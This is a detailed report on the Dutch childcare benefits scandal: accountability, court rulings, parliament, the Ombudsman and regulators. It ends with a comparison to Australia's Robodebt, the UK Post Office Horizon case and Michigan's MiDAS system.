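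The Dutch government still lacks settled rules on when risk selection counts as automated decision-making. In a March 2025 letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate, it acknowledged that, after the SCHUFA ruling, preparatory steps can count. Later that year it told parliament that risk selection followed by human intervention falls outside the ban on automated decision-making under certain conditions, but that the norms had not yet "crystallised" (Tweede Kamer, 2025). By then the tax authority was using more than 100 selection tools. For more than half of them, it had based the selection criteria on general experience or had not documented their origin, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for choosing them.

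### Who resigned

Ministers paid the most visible price, although several soon held high office again.

- Frans Weekers resigned in January 2014, but over a different problem. A new anti-fraud rule about bank accounts had delayed many people's benefits.
- Menno Snel resigned as state secretary on 18 December 2019. In 2022 the Dutch government nominated him to lead the European Stability Mechanism, the eurozone's bailout fund, but the post went to someone else.
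- Lodewijk Asscher gave up the leadership of the Labour Party on 14 January 2021.
- Eric Wiebes, by then minister of economic affairs, left office at once when the cabinet resigned the next day. Most of his colleagues stayed on as caretakers.
- Mark Rutte resigned with his cabinet, led the next one from January 2022, and became secretary-general of NATO in October 2024.
- Wopke Hoekstra, the finance minister, became foreign minister in 2022 and a European commissioner in 2023.

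The best-known departure among officials was that of Jaap Uijlenbroek, the tax authority's director-general, in January 2020. Hoekstra had reportedly lost confidence in him. Much less is publicly known about formal discipline. DutchNews.nl's *Civil servants ‘promised immunity from disciplinary action’ over childcare scandal* (2020), citing RTL Nieuws, reports that before he left, Uijlenbroek had agreed to terms with three employees who were to cooperate with internal auditors. His draft memo stated that individual civil servants had committed "no culpable actions" and that whatever they disclosed would stay out of their personnel files. The ministry's secretary-general sent it back with a note that crimes could not be ruled out in advance.

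### Why nobody was prosecuted

In May 2020 the two new state secretaries at Finance reported suspected crimes at their own tax authority. The complaint, Ministerie van Financiën's *Aangifte* (2020), mentioned the offences of discrimination in the exercise of a profession and *knevelarij*, in which an official demands or withholds money as if it were owed to the state, knowing it is not.

The public prosecution service decided on 7 January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation. It gave its reasons in Openbaar Ministerie's *Beslissing op uw aangifte van 19 mei 2020* (2021):

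- Stopping an allowance was not *knevelarij*, because the officials had not pretended that parents owed the state money. It was the state that owed money to the parents.
- Nor were the repayment demands, because officials had applied the law as the Council of State interpreted it at the time. They could not have known that the parents did not owe the money.
- Officials had searched for applicants of Ghanaian, Romanian and Bulgarian nationality, which the prosecutors regarded as an indirect distinction by race. It was not a crime, in their view, because they found no sign that officials had then judged these applicants' entitlement by a different standard.

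The reasoning about discrimination treats selecting people for a check as separate from deciding their cases, much as the ministry's defence of the model did. But under the all-or-nothing approach the check itself was dangerous, so equal treatment during it did not help people who would otherwise never have been checked. In the Bulgarian case, the search produced 363 people, officials demanded evidence from 246 of them, and 77 lost an allowance.

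The prosecutors added that they could not have brought a case anyway. Under Supreme Court rulings the Dutch state is immune from prosecution, and they concluded that officials share this immunity if they believed they were acting in the public interest and sought no personal gain. They considered accountability for such acts a matter for politics rather than the criminal courts. The prosecutors had not seen the thousands of individual files and saw no reason to request them.

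On 13 July 2022, the Court of Appeal in The Hague rejected victims' complaint against the decision not to prosecute. However, it disagreed with the prosecutors, finding that the tax authority had deliberately processed applicants' nationality or origin from November 2013 to 2019, which gave rise to a reasonable suspicion. Officials nevertheless shared the state's immunity in principle, the trade publication Taxence reported. No further appeal was possible, according to the Ministerie van Financiën (2022). Twenty victims also filed a complaint against five current and former ministers, as Nextens reported, but this did not lead to a prosecution either.

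The only financial penalties on the tax administration were two fines from the data protection authority, one for the use of nationality and one for the FSV register, which came to €6.45 million in total. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the authority imposed the first on the minister of Finance as the holder of the office and based it on the general requirement that personal data be processed lawfully, not on Article 22. Nextens pointed out that with the second fine, one part of the government was in effect fining another. No official or minister lost any money. The fines did establish publicly that the state had broken the law, and closer supervision followed. The tax administration was still under intensified supervision in March 2026, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026).

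### Whether blaming individuals would help

One view is that officials will keep suppressing warnings as long as they face no consequences for it. No one faced any for the refusal of January 2015 or for failing to tell Wiebes. If the officials had expected to defend the refusal publicly under their own names, they would have had a reason to let their ministers decide. The immunity rule makes this worse because it protects officials who sincerely believed they were serving the public, as most people in this case probably did.

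The opposing view is that the threat of punishment makes people hide mistakes. In a 1996 study of hospital teams, Amy Edmondson found that nurses reported more medication errors where they expected less blame, which suggests that nurses on other teams left errors unreported out of fear. Some evidence from the Dutch case supports this view. Three employees obtained assurances about their personnel files before speaking to auditors, and a key manager refused to talk to PwC about the Palmen memo. When the prosecutors closed the case, the ministry's secretary-general wrote to staff that it had probably been at the back of many of their minds (SCO-secretariaat DGO-Fin, *Nieuwsbrief reactie SG Financiën op besluit OM*, 2021).

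But fear of prosecution cannot explain why warnings failed between 2012 and 2017, when officials did not pass on the most important information even though nobody was threatening to prosecute them. Weekers's successors may even have learned the wrong lesson from his resignation, that late payments end a minister's career while unjust repayment demands do not.

The two views conflict less if they apply to different acts. A reviewer who reports a mistake needs protection, or the agency will not hear about it. A manager or ministry that rejects a warning has made a decision, and it is possible to record who made it and why without treating it as a crime. In 2015, Wiebes would have learned from such a record that Social Affairs had refused, and he had already promised to call Asscher if it did.

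## Why courts, parliament and watchdogs acted late

Officials could reject a warning without anyone outside the government hearing of it, so parents depended on the courts, parliament, the National Ombudsman and the data protection authority. These bodies can correct a mistake in one family's case and show the government that a policy is doing harm. Until 2017 they did little of either, although judges and members of parliament had known for years about the large repayments.

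### How the highest court came to support full recovery

In 2009 Benefits chose a strict reading of the law over the proportionate one that the State Advocate had recommended. The State Advocate thought that even under the strict reading, an allowance of zero should be provisional, and parents had to get a chance to show what the childcare had cost them. Benefits kept the zero allowance but dropped the individual assessment. According to the House of Representatives, Benefits asked the courts to confirm this choice instead of putting it to politicians.

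The size of the allowance under the Childcare Act depends on what parents can afford and what the childcare costs. Under section 26 of the General Act on Means-Tested Benefits, parents who have received too much owe the full amount of the repayment. The Council of State interpreted the Childcare Act to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid all the costs were entitled to nothing, so the "full amount" they owed under section 26 became the whole year's allowance.

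Section 26's requirement to repay debts in full would have done little harm by itself. Under proportionate recovery, a parent who left €100 unpaid would have owed less than €100. Such parents owed a whole year's allowance only because the court accepted that their entitlement was zero.

| Ruling | Problem with the parent's claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2011 | The contract lacked the hourly price, the annual hours and the duration | No entitlement |
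| July 2013 | The parent paid the contributions for 2008 and 2009 only in 2013 | No entitlement for either year |
| June 2016 | The parent could prove only part of the costs for 2009 to 2011 | No entitlement, not even to a proportionate part |
| 2018 | €190 of €17,062 was unpaid | No entitlement |
| April 2019 | €115.44 of €11,891 was unpaid | The gap was too small to deny the allowance |
| October 2019 | The parent could not prove full payment and faced a demand for €34,566 | Benefits may award part of the allowance and must weigh the consequences |

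The parents in the 2018 and April 2019 cases had each left about 1 percent of the costs unpaid. In the April 2019 case, the judges gave weight to the parent's record of paying every month on receiving an invoice.

Some parents also invoked a general rule of Dutch administrative law that the harm a decision does to a citizen must not be out of proportion to its purpose. The Council of State answered that the rule applied only where a statute gave the authority a choice, and that this statute did not. In 2014 it also rejected an argument based on the European protection of property, on the ground that an advance did not yet belong to the parent. The law professor Sjoerd Zijlstra, who analysed the rulings for the first parliamentary inquiry, concluded that the court had not tested proportionality at all.

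### Benefits and the judges relied on each other

In the 2016 case, the judges asked Benefits to explain its position. Benefits replied that the law did not let it take account of what a parent had paid, so it had made no policy on this. It also rejected a threshold that would let parents keep their allowance if they could prove, say, 95 percent of the costs. It said any such percentage would be arbitrary and parents might adjust their behaviour to it. The Council of State agreed with Benefits' reading of the law. Benefits could then cite the highest court in support of full recovery, and the judges never had a milder policy to approve.

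When the judges asked again in 2019, Benefits defended the rule mainly as a deterrent. It argued that some parents would overstate their costs and gamble on not being checked if they risked only a lower allowance. That is a reason to want a strict rule, but it does not show that the law requires one.

Specialists disagree about whether Benefits could have broken this circle. A.T. Marseille, a law professor who testified to the inquiry, was convinced that the courts would have accepted a proportionate policy if Benefits had adopted one at the start. Zijlstra thought this possible but unlikely. Michiel Scheltema, a former government commissioner for administrative law, argued that Benefits should have changed course before the judges did, because it was better placed to weigh reports about families in debt.

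Benefits had chosen on its own to ignore rounding differences between the costs and the payments, and the Council of State allowed it. This supports Marseille's view, because it shows that the judges would accept at least a little leniency when Benefits proposed it, though this concession was far smaller than proportionate recovery.

The judges also met little resistance from other lawyers. *Mens of computer* (Bolhuis, 2021) summarises the findings of the courts' later review of their own conduct. Most administrative judges saw little room for a milder approach, even when they thought the outcome disproportionate. A small minority, mainly in Rotterdam and The Hague, departed from the strict line, but the Council of State overturned such rulings on appeal.

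Legal scholars could have criticised the rulings without that risk, but Zijlstra found no published criticism before 2018, when H.A. Elbert, a former tax inspector, wrote about them. Scheltema criticised the rulings in a lecture on 5 April 2019, with several of the court's judges in the audience. The ruling on the €115.44 followed nineteen days later, which may be a coincidence.

### The reversal and the court's account of itself

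On 23 October 2019 the Council of State reinterpreted both provisions, although their wording had not changed. It accepted that a strict rule might deter abuse, but no longer thought this justified taking the whole allowance from someone who had paid part of the costs. It also ruled that Benefits could reduce or waive a repayment in special circumstances.

The judges explained that they had seen the serious financial consequences in many cases over the years. They also cited the Ombudsman's 2017 report and two publications on problem debts and on how much self-reliance the state can expect of people, both by the Scientific Council for Government Policy, an official advisory body.

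Marseille welcomed the result but criticised the explanation. He thought the court should have admitted that its earlier interpretation of the Childcare Act was wrong, instead of presenting the change as a response to new insight into the consequences. He accused it of having wilfully adopted "a position of helplessness". He was milder about section 26, which he also considered strict on a first reading. This division of blame seems fair, because the zero entitlement caused most of the harm and had the weakest basis in the text.

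The court's president, van Ettekoven (2021), responded on 15 January 2021, the day the cabinet resigned. He called it decidedly unusual for a parliamentary committee to pass legal judgment on the highest administrative court. But he conceded that the court had gone along with the strict line for too long and should have done more with attempts to soften it, such as the Rotterdam court's in 2013.

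The judges' own review, *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken*, followed in November 2021, published by the Council of State (Raad van State). The parliamentary inquiry had asked for it, and an outside committee under Henk Kummeling, the rector of Utrecht University, supervised it. According to Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire*, the court acknowledged that it had followed the all-or-nothing line from 2011 to October 2019 and regretted giving it up too late. In a letter to parliament, the Council of State conveyed the judges' apology to the parents and said the parents had deserved better legal protection.

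The second parliamentary inquiry also recommended moving the judicial division out of the Council of State and into the ordinary judiciary, the House of Representatives reports. Judges who work in the same institution as the government's legislative advisers may be too ready to defer to the legislature. In this case, though, the advisers had asked for a hardship clause in 2004, and the judges later treated its absence as a reason for full recovery. Most judges outside the Council of State also followed the strict line, although they risked being overruled if they did not. Moving the division might make it more independent, but that alone would not have led to a different interpretation.

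### Objections that parents could hardly make

Parents had to file an objection with Benefits before they could go to court. In CAF 11, Benefits had not told them which documents were missing or inadequate, so they could not easily explain why its decision was wrong. Many objected anyway, but Benefits fell far behind in handling the objections and did not tell parents about the delay. From September 2014, parents also could not reapply for the allowance, so a family might have to go without it until the dispute ended.

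The people handling objections were not independent of the official who had made the first decision. In weekly reports, CAF staff treated it as unlikely that parents had acted in good faith or could show that their applications were in order. In June 2019 officials noted in a factsheet that staff had received orders to examine the CAF 11 parents' evidence very critically: "We had to find something." This passage was missing from the next set of factsheets, two days later.

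The law also entitled parents to a second chance to supply documents. After the Ombudsman pointed this out in 2017, Benefits changed its practice for CAF cases, fraud investigations and some intensive checks. It extended the change to its other work only in 2020, after press coverage and further questions from the Ombudsman.

Courts did not always see all the evidence. In May 2019 officials told state secretary Menno Snel that Benefits had failed to produce all the documents in proceedings about another case, CAF 16. A judge who sees only part of a file may wrongly find that a decision was made carefully, and the parent's lawyer cannot cite an undisclosed document to challenge it.

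The outcomes of this procedure then served as evidence about the parents. In a presentation probably meant for state secretary Eric Wiebes, officials stated that, after Benefits had assessed the parents' objections, 87 percent of those in a case called De Parel had no right to the allowance. The figure could mean that most of them had broken the rules, or that parents could rarely win under this procedure.

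In October 2018, the government first offered compensation for the delays, at €500 for each half-year beyond two years that an objection in CAF 11 had taken. Snel had asked for the legal maximum and was astonished at how low it was, but he did not order a search for ways to pay more.

### Parliament's part in the hard line

Parliament could have softened the rule before most of the harm occurred, but it did not change the law. In November 2010 it asked the government to recover the money from fraudulent childminding agencies and not from parents who had acted in good faith. Henk Kamp, then minister of Social Affairs, replied in January 2011 that the law required the parents to repay, and that they could take the childminding agency to court themselves.

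After the Bulgarian fraud in 2013, state secretary Frans Weekers told members of parliament in a debate that stricter checks could also affect honest people. Most speakers wanted even tougher measures. Both chambers unanimously passed an anti-fraud bill within about six months of the debate. The Council of State's advisers had warned that the bill would weaken people's legal certainty and access to justice, and that such haste made careful examination difficult.

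A second chance came in the 2015–2016 parliamentary year, when two members proposed a milder rule under which parents deceived by De Parel would repay only their missing contributions. The House voted against it. Members may have believed they were dealing with fraudsters, as Wiebes did after his officials briefed him.

The second inquiry held parliament partly responsible for this history. It found that members had passed poor laws and failed to fix them, and that they and journalists had driven the demand for a tough fraud policy.

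### Wrong answers and withheld documents

Even members of parliament who asked about the parents often received wrong or incomplete answers. After the Ombudsman's report, Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat, asked Wiebes whether abruptly stopping benefits and demanding repayment in 2014 had caused anyone unnecessary and significant harm. Wiebes replied in September 2017: "There is no evidence of that."

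In the same answers, published by the Tweede Kamer, Wiebes conceded that individual parents had been inconvenienced, but said the method had suited the political and social climate of the time. He later called his denial incomprehensible, astonishing, wrong and idiotic. The inquiry dates the answers to 15 September, while his successor, Snel (2017), gives the 14th. Wiebes had received the Ombudsman's report about five weeks before either date.

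On 8 September, Wiebes's officials sent him a memo on the legal consequences of apologising, Ministerie van Financiën's *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers* (2017). He did not object to an apology but wrote that "we should not be too humble".

The government could also withhold documents from parliament by saying they contained officials' "personal policy views". Freedom of information law protects such views so that civil servants can advise candidly. When MPs asked for internal papers on CAF 11 before a debate on 4 July 2019, Snel replied that documents for internal consultation should not become the subject of political debate.

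Prime minister Mark Rutte defended this principle, which others called the "Rutte doctrine". He told the inquiry that officials and ministers must be able to exchange papers freely until they have made a decision. This is reasonable for advice on a choice the government still has to make, but it is a poor reason to withhold an account of what an agency has already done to people. The inquiry found that ministries regularly stretched the exception too far. In 2020 they used it to remove the most important passages from the Palmen memo.

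Journalists faced similar delays. Trouw and RTL Nieuws made an extensive freedom of information request in July 2019. By November the legal deadline had long passed, but officials advised Rutte to pay a penalty rather than release the papers before the Donner committee reported. He agreed, and later argued that the delay was limited and had allowed the government to publish everything at once.

Parliament could get ministers to act when it insisted. In August 2019 Snel learned that 8,405 parents were involved in other CAF cases and that 4,527 of them had outstanding debts. His officials advised against a general pause in debt collection because it might look like an admission that those cases had also gone wrong. He followed their advice, although they had warned him that some families could lose their homes. On 4 November three MPs proposed that he stop the collection. He suspended it for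 all benefits, and told the inquiry that he had needed the pressure.

### An Ombudsman's report about one case

The National Ombudsman investigated CAF 11 more than a year before the government changed its view of the case, but he too started late. When Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for parents in the case, first asked him for help, he referred her to the tax authority's complaints department. She returned in March 2016 because she had made no progress, and he sent her back again. They met in September, and he opened his investigation in November. An ombudsman normally lets an agency deal with a complaint first, but this agency had already left the parents' objections unanswered.

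*Geen powerplay maar fair play*, by his investigators van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder (2017), examined how Benefits had treated 232 families. The report is dated 9 August 2017. The first inquiry once gives the date as 19 August, apparently by mistake, and the tax authority's reply (Belastingdienst, 2017) refers to a covering letter of 7 August.

The Ombudsman found that Benefits had not treated the parents fairly when it stopped their allowances or afterwards, and had put them in an impossible position for a long time. He made four recommendations:

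- Benefits should follow the legal procedure when it stopped or investigated an allowance.
- It should tell parents exactly which documents were missing or inadequate.
- It should apologise to the parents it had harmed and offer them compensation.
- It should reconsider the rejected objections within three months if parents had supplied the required information.

None of these would have ended the all-or-nothing approach. The benefits office could follow the correct procedure, name the missing document and still reclaim the whole year's allowance.

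Officials proposed apologising only to parents who turned out to be entitled to the allowance, and leaving it to parents to claim damages. Snel agreed in November 2017. He told the inquiry that he had found the Ombudsman's report powerful, but that "the good news" was that the government was carrying out all its recommendations. In fact, the government was not offering the compensation the Ombudsman had asked for.

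Wiebes, Snel and the tax authority's director-general all regarded CAF 11 as an isolated case. In 2016, Benefits had changed how it stopped allowances, so they assumed the problem could not recur. Nobody checked how many earlier cases there were. The childcare director at the Ministry of Social Affairs was shocked by the report but did not mention it to her state secretary. Finance also assured her that it could not happen again.

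The Ombudsman kept pursuing the matter in 2018. His staff met officials in January (Belastingdienst, 2018), and in April he was still asking about apologies and the number of objections and appeals. Members of parliament asked about the report on 6 March and received answers on 15 May (Tweede Kamer, 2018). But many of these exchanges concerned the government's treatment of one group of parents. The Ombudsman could not impose a remedy, and officials could do much of what he asked without looking into other cases.

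### A privacy finding after the model had stopped

The data protection authority was even later, publishing its findings on nationality in July 2020, eight months after Benefits had stopped using the risk classification model. Its finding about the nationality indicator covered at least March 2016 to October 2018, so it came too late to protect applicants from that period.

People outside the agency had raised the subject earlier. González Pérez wanted to discuss nationality when she met Benefits in the spring of 2017, but its staff asked her for more documents about individual parents. The second inquiry recommended a larger budget for the authority, which suggests it thought the authority lacked capacity. With more money, the authority might have investigated the data earlier, but as a privacy regulator it has no general power to decide whether reclaiming a year's allowance is fair.

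### How a lawyer, members of parliament and reporters got through

González Pérez represented dozens of CAF 11 parents and could see that Benefits had treated them the same way, whereas a single family might have believed it had simply lost a document. In March 2017 she won a CAF 11 case at the Council of State, but in May Benefits sent her another request for information, and she then turned to Omtzigt. By her account, Benefits did not really carry out the ruling until December 2019.

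Omtzigt and other members kept asking questions when the answers were unsatisfactory. In a Tweede Kamer plenary debate in the 2018–2019 session, a member said the tax authority had apologised only after six sets of parliamentary questions, reports by the Ombudsman and the Children's Ombudsman, and a cancelled debate. Renske Leijten's Socialist Party ran a hotline for parents and gave Snel a collection of their cases in August 2019. These cases, press reports and a request from the House's finance committee led officials to tell Snel in detail how they used the malice or gross negligence label.

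Reporters asked the decisive questions about CAF 11. On 28 May 2019 Trouw and RTL Nieuws asked the Ministry of Finance whether there had been any fraud at the childminding agency, and when the first reports of it had arrived. While drawing up a chronology to answer them, officials discovered that the tax authority had misinformed parliament by claiming that the municipal health service had sent its reports in 2013. They also saw how carelessly Benefits had stopped the allowances.

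The news organisations published on 29 May, six days before Snel heard the results of the team leader's review at Benefits. The effects of the reporting and the review are impossible to separate. The team leader knew the file, while the reporters gave the ministry a deadline and the prospect of public embarrassment.

In its response to the inquiry, the cabinet credited a few persistent people in journalism, the legal profession, parliament and the government itself. The outsiders among them did not depend on Benefits for their jobs or approval. They could compare many cases, and they could force a reply through an appeal, a parliamentary question or a news story.

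Independence and experience with the disputes were not enough by themselves. The Council of State had both, having seen more of these disputes than anyone outside Benefits, yet it upheld the strict rule for eight years. Reporters and members of parliament were just as independent in 2013, when they called for tougher action against fraud. By 2019 some of them were asking whether there was evidence against these particular families. The judges had not needed to answer that question because, under their reading of the law, a missing payment was enough to rule against a family.

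Hardly anyone in charge had spoken to the families either. Wiebes told the inquiry that he should have visited the Ombudsman, who could have introduced him to some of the parents. Snel met a group of parents on 11 June 2019, more than a year and a half after taking office. The meeting strengthened his resolve to compensate them, and he thought he might have decided to do so sooner if he had met them earlier.

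## Whether the same causes appear in other countries' systems

The Dutch record shows several weaknesses working together, but one case cannot show which of them matter elsewhere. Australia's Robodebt scheme, the British Post Office's Horizon system and Michigan's MiDAS system for detecting unemployment fraud are documented well enough for a comparison, because litigation and official reviews revealed much of what the organisations knew.

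Australia's Robodebt is the closest case to the Dutch one in time and subject. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to reclaim welfare benefits from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023.

### How Robodebt produced debts that did not exist

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's data showed earnings over longer periods, usually a year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the tax data with what people had reported. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, the department could spread the income evenly over the period, a method called income averaging.

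In an invented example, a student works for half the year, earns A$26,000, and truthfully reports no income during the 13 fortnights on benefit. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the year, or A$1,000 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400, the student seems to have received A$300 too much in each of the 13 fortnights. The department therefore demands A$3,900, although the student owes nothing.

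Averaging income worked only for people with steady earnings. An expert for the Royal Commission pointed out on Austaxpolicy that it was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Officials had seldom used averaging before, and then usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence of regular income, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

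Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove the department wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60 percent did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed. As in the Netherlands, officials could treat a failure to respond as grounds for taking money.

The department had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95 percent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. That figure does not measure the size of the differences, but it was enough reason for the department to stop and find out how large they were.

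A later statistic was as misleading as the Dutch hit rate. The department announced that about 80 percent of the people it had sent initial letters to in the second half of 2016 turned out to have a debt. Critics called this a 20 percent error rate, but even that was too low, because not all the debts in the other 80 percent were real.

### How officials got around the legal advice

Human Services carried out welfare policy, while a separate Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law. In June 2014 staff at Human Services, who were not lawyers, wrote that legislation was no barrier to the plan because they had misread a provision that allowed averaging only in particular circumstances. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, a law journal article, recounts that Social Services asked its own lawyers, who advised that November that the proposed averaging did not comply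 with the legislation.

Social Services told Human Services in January 2015 that the plan needed a change in the law. Human Services then removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its draft brief, although it still intended to average. In February the minister for social services, Scott Morrison, signed a version stating that legislation was necessary. By the time the proposal reached a cabinet committee in March, it no longer mentioned averaging, and it stated that the department would not change how it calculated overpayments.

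The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had changed. AAP's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* reports that Morrison says he relied on his departments and that their advice was wrong. Both accounts can be true, as with Asscher and Wiebes in the Netherlands. The officials gave Morrison contradictory documents, and he did not ask about the contradiction.

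The government wanted to save money on welfare, and Morrison had said so publicly and to senior officials. It budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion over eight years. The scheme saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million, including the cost of winding it back, so the government lost about A$565 million. The private debt collectors it hired worked on commission.

Dutch ministries had also counted on income from corrections. But the Australian savings target depended more directly on the faulty method, averaging. The Royal Commission concluded that the government could not have achieved the promised savings without it.

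### Losing in the tribunal without changing the scheme

In the Netherlands, the highest court supported the agency until 2019, but Australian recipients could win much earlier. On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He ordered Human Services to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records.

The department did not appeal, and one of its lawyers had concluded that it had no grounds to. It carried out rulings like this for the people who had won them and went on averaging income for everyone else. An appeal would have made the legal question public. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a speech on the Federal Court of Australia's website, explains that decisions at the tribunal's first level were unpublished and its hearings were private. The next recipient therefore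 could not easily learn that someone else had won on the same point.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a Federal Court judge, who said in 2021 that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding these rulings or appealing against them. The Australian experience makes it doubtful that an earlier defeat in court alone would have protected the Dutch parents. An agency can obey a ruling in one case without changing its policy, as Benefits did after March 2017.

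Other warnings met a similar fate:

- In January 2017 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, emailed the head of Human Services about the scheme's faults. The Royal Commission found that the head had failed to engage with her concerns.
- The same month an acting head asked for legal advice on averaging. Officials stopped work on it on the instructions of the permanent head, according to the Royal Commission.
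- PwC nearly finished a critical report that year, but the department never took delivery of it.
- In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion on whether averaging was lawful. The department paid the bill but never had the opinion finalised, and went on raising debts for more than a year.

PwC's investigation in the Netherlands did not establish that anyone had hidden the Palmen memo on purpose, but Australian findings do include deliberate deception. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, the Department of Social Services first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then falsely told him that the scheme had changed since that advice. The Ombudsman relied on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and ministers and officials cited his report to defend the scheme for the next two years.

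### How Robodebt ended and what followed

Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. Government lawyers advised in March that Masterton had good prospects, but the government took five months to put the question to the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser. His opinion arrived on 24 September. The responsible minister learned of it on 29 October, and on 19 November he announced that the department would no longer raise debts from averaging alone. A class action began the same day. The scheme closed completely in June 2020.

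The government repaid about A$746 million to 381,000 people, according to IPAA Queensland's *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), and wrote off about A$1.75 billion in debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) included a legal framework for automated decisions, publication of important first-level tribunal rulings and a duty on officials to assist the Ombudsman. The government accepted all 56 recommendations it counted, at least in principle (Australian Government, *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). In March 2026 a member of parliament was still calling for a law on automated decision-making (Chaney, 2026, *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*).

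The Royal Commission also referred Morrison and five officials to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, as Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found serious corrupt conduct by two of the officials but not by Morrison or the other three, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*.

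One of the two, Mark Withnell of Human Services, had deliberately misled colleagues at Social Services by telling them the scheme would not use averaging. The other, Serena Wilson of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission thought Withnell had also meant to mislead the cabinet, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission, in its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), was not satisfied that he had. It thought colleagues might by then have persuaded him that the scheme needed no new law.

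Neither case went to the prosecutors. The law did not allow what Withnell and Wilson had told the investigators to be used in a criminal trial, and the other evidence was too weak. No official has faced trial in either country, but Australia has at least established publicly who misled whom.

### Horizon and MiDAS

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. Errors in the software could make cash appear to be missing. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters make up these apparent shortfalls, and courts convicted more than 900 people on evidence from Horizon, about 700 of them in prosecutions the Post Office brought itself. Subpostmasters who phoned for help often heard that nobody else had the problem.

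The magazine *Computer Weekly* reported on the complaints in 2009. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister working for the Post Office's law firm, advised that Fujitsu's expert witness had failed to tell courts about errors he knew of. People convicted on that witness's evidence should have heard about this promptly, but the advice came to light only during appeals in 2020.

The prosecutions had largely stopped by 2015, but the Post Office kept defending the software until 555 claimants won their case against it in the High Court in 2019. In 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions.

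Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013 and cut about a third of its staff. The system searched for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records, and in some cases it spread earnings evenly over a quarter, much as Robodebt did over a year. It sent claimants an online questionnaire, often to accounts they no longer used. If they did not answer within ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud without human involvement. They then had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of four times the amount.

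Claimants' lawyers noticed the pattern, and a federal lawsuit followed in April 2015. The agency stopped the fully automated fraud decisions later that year and then reviewed its past cases. Robert Charette reported in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018) that the finding of fraud was wrong in 85 percent of 40,195 fully automated cases and in 44 percent of 22,589 cases in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so staff involvement may not explain the whole gap.

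### Five causes compared

| Cause | Dutch childcare allowance | Robodebt | Horizon | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for finding wrongdoing | Present: corrections had to recoup the cost of checks | Present: the budget relied on the savings | Weak: a former investigator described bonuses tied to recovered losses, but the Post Office mainly wanted to protect its system | Present: penalties went into a fund for the agency's costs |
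| No independent measure of error | Present | Absent: the department's own test and the tribunal both revealed errors | Present: the disputed system supplied the evidence of the loss | Present until the agency reviewed its cases |
| Warnings contained internally | Present | Present, partly through deception | Present | Unclear: the best-known warnings came from outside |
| Divided responsibility | Present | Present | Partial: Fujitsu knew the software, but the Post Office both investigated and prosecuted | Weak: contractors built the system, but one agency ran it and decided |
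| Burden of proof on the accused | Present | Present | Present | Present |

The burden of proof is the only cause clearly present in all four cases. It explains how an error could become a debt or a conviction without anyone having to establish the facts. It also hid mistakes, because missing documents could look like cheating in the records.

The missing measure of error matters less than the Dutch case alone would suggest. Australia's Department of Human Services had figures that cast doubt on almost every averaged debt, and it launched the scheme anyway. Such figures help only if officials are prepared to act on them, and the Australian officials had promised savings that depended on the faulty method.

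Divided responsibility also contributed to only some of these failures. It let Human Services keep information from Social Services, but the Post Office did great harm with its powers concentrated. As the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, it could take a case to court without having to convince anyone outside the organisation.

Robodebt and Horizon involved no machine learning, so this kind of harm does not require a self-learning model. The Royal Commission described Robodebt's automation as rigid business rules, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Its central error was one of simple division. Anyone who knew the method could work out why it failed for a student with a holiday job, yet the scheme lasted more than four years. The Dutch model was harder to understand, but being able to explain a system does not guarantee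 that anyone will correct it.

Software still allowed Human Services to raise far more debts than before, and the Royal Commission considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. That does not fully explain the harm, because the department was already averaging incomes in a manual programme a year before the online system started. It also continued averaging after February 2017, when it added a manual step before each averaged calculation.

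### Two studies of larger groups of cases

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns across 40 systems that critics had wanted withdrawn. They searched research articles, news reports and three databases of AI incidents, consulted experts, and chose cases from different fields with enough public documentation to build a timeline. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems.

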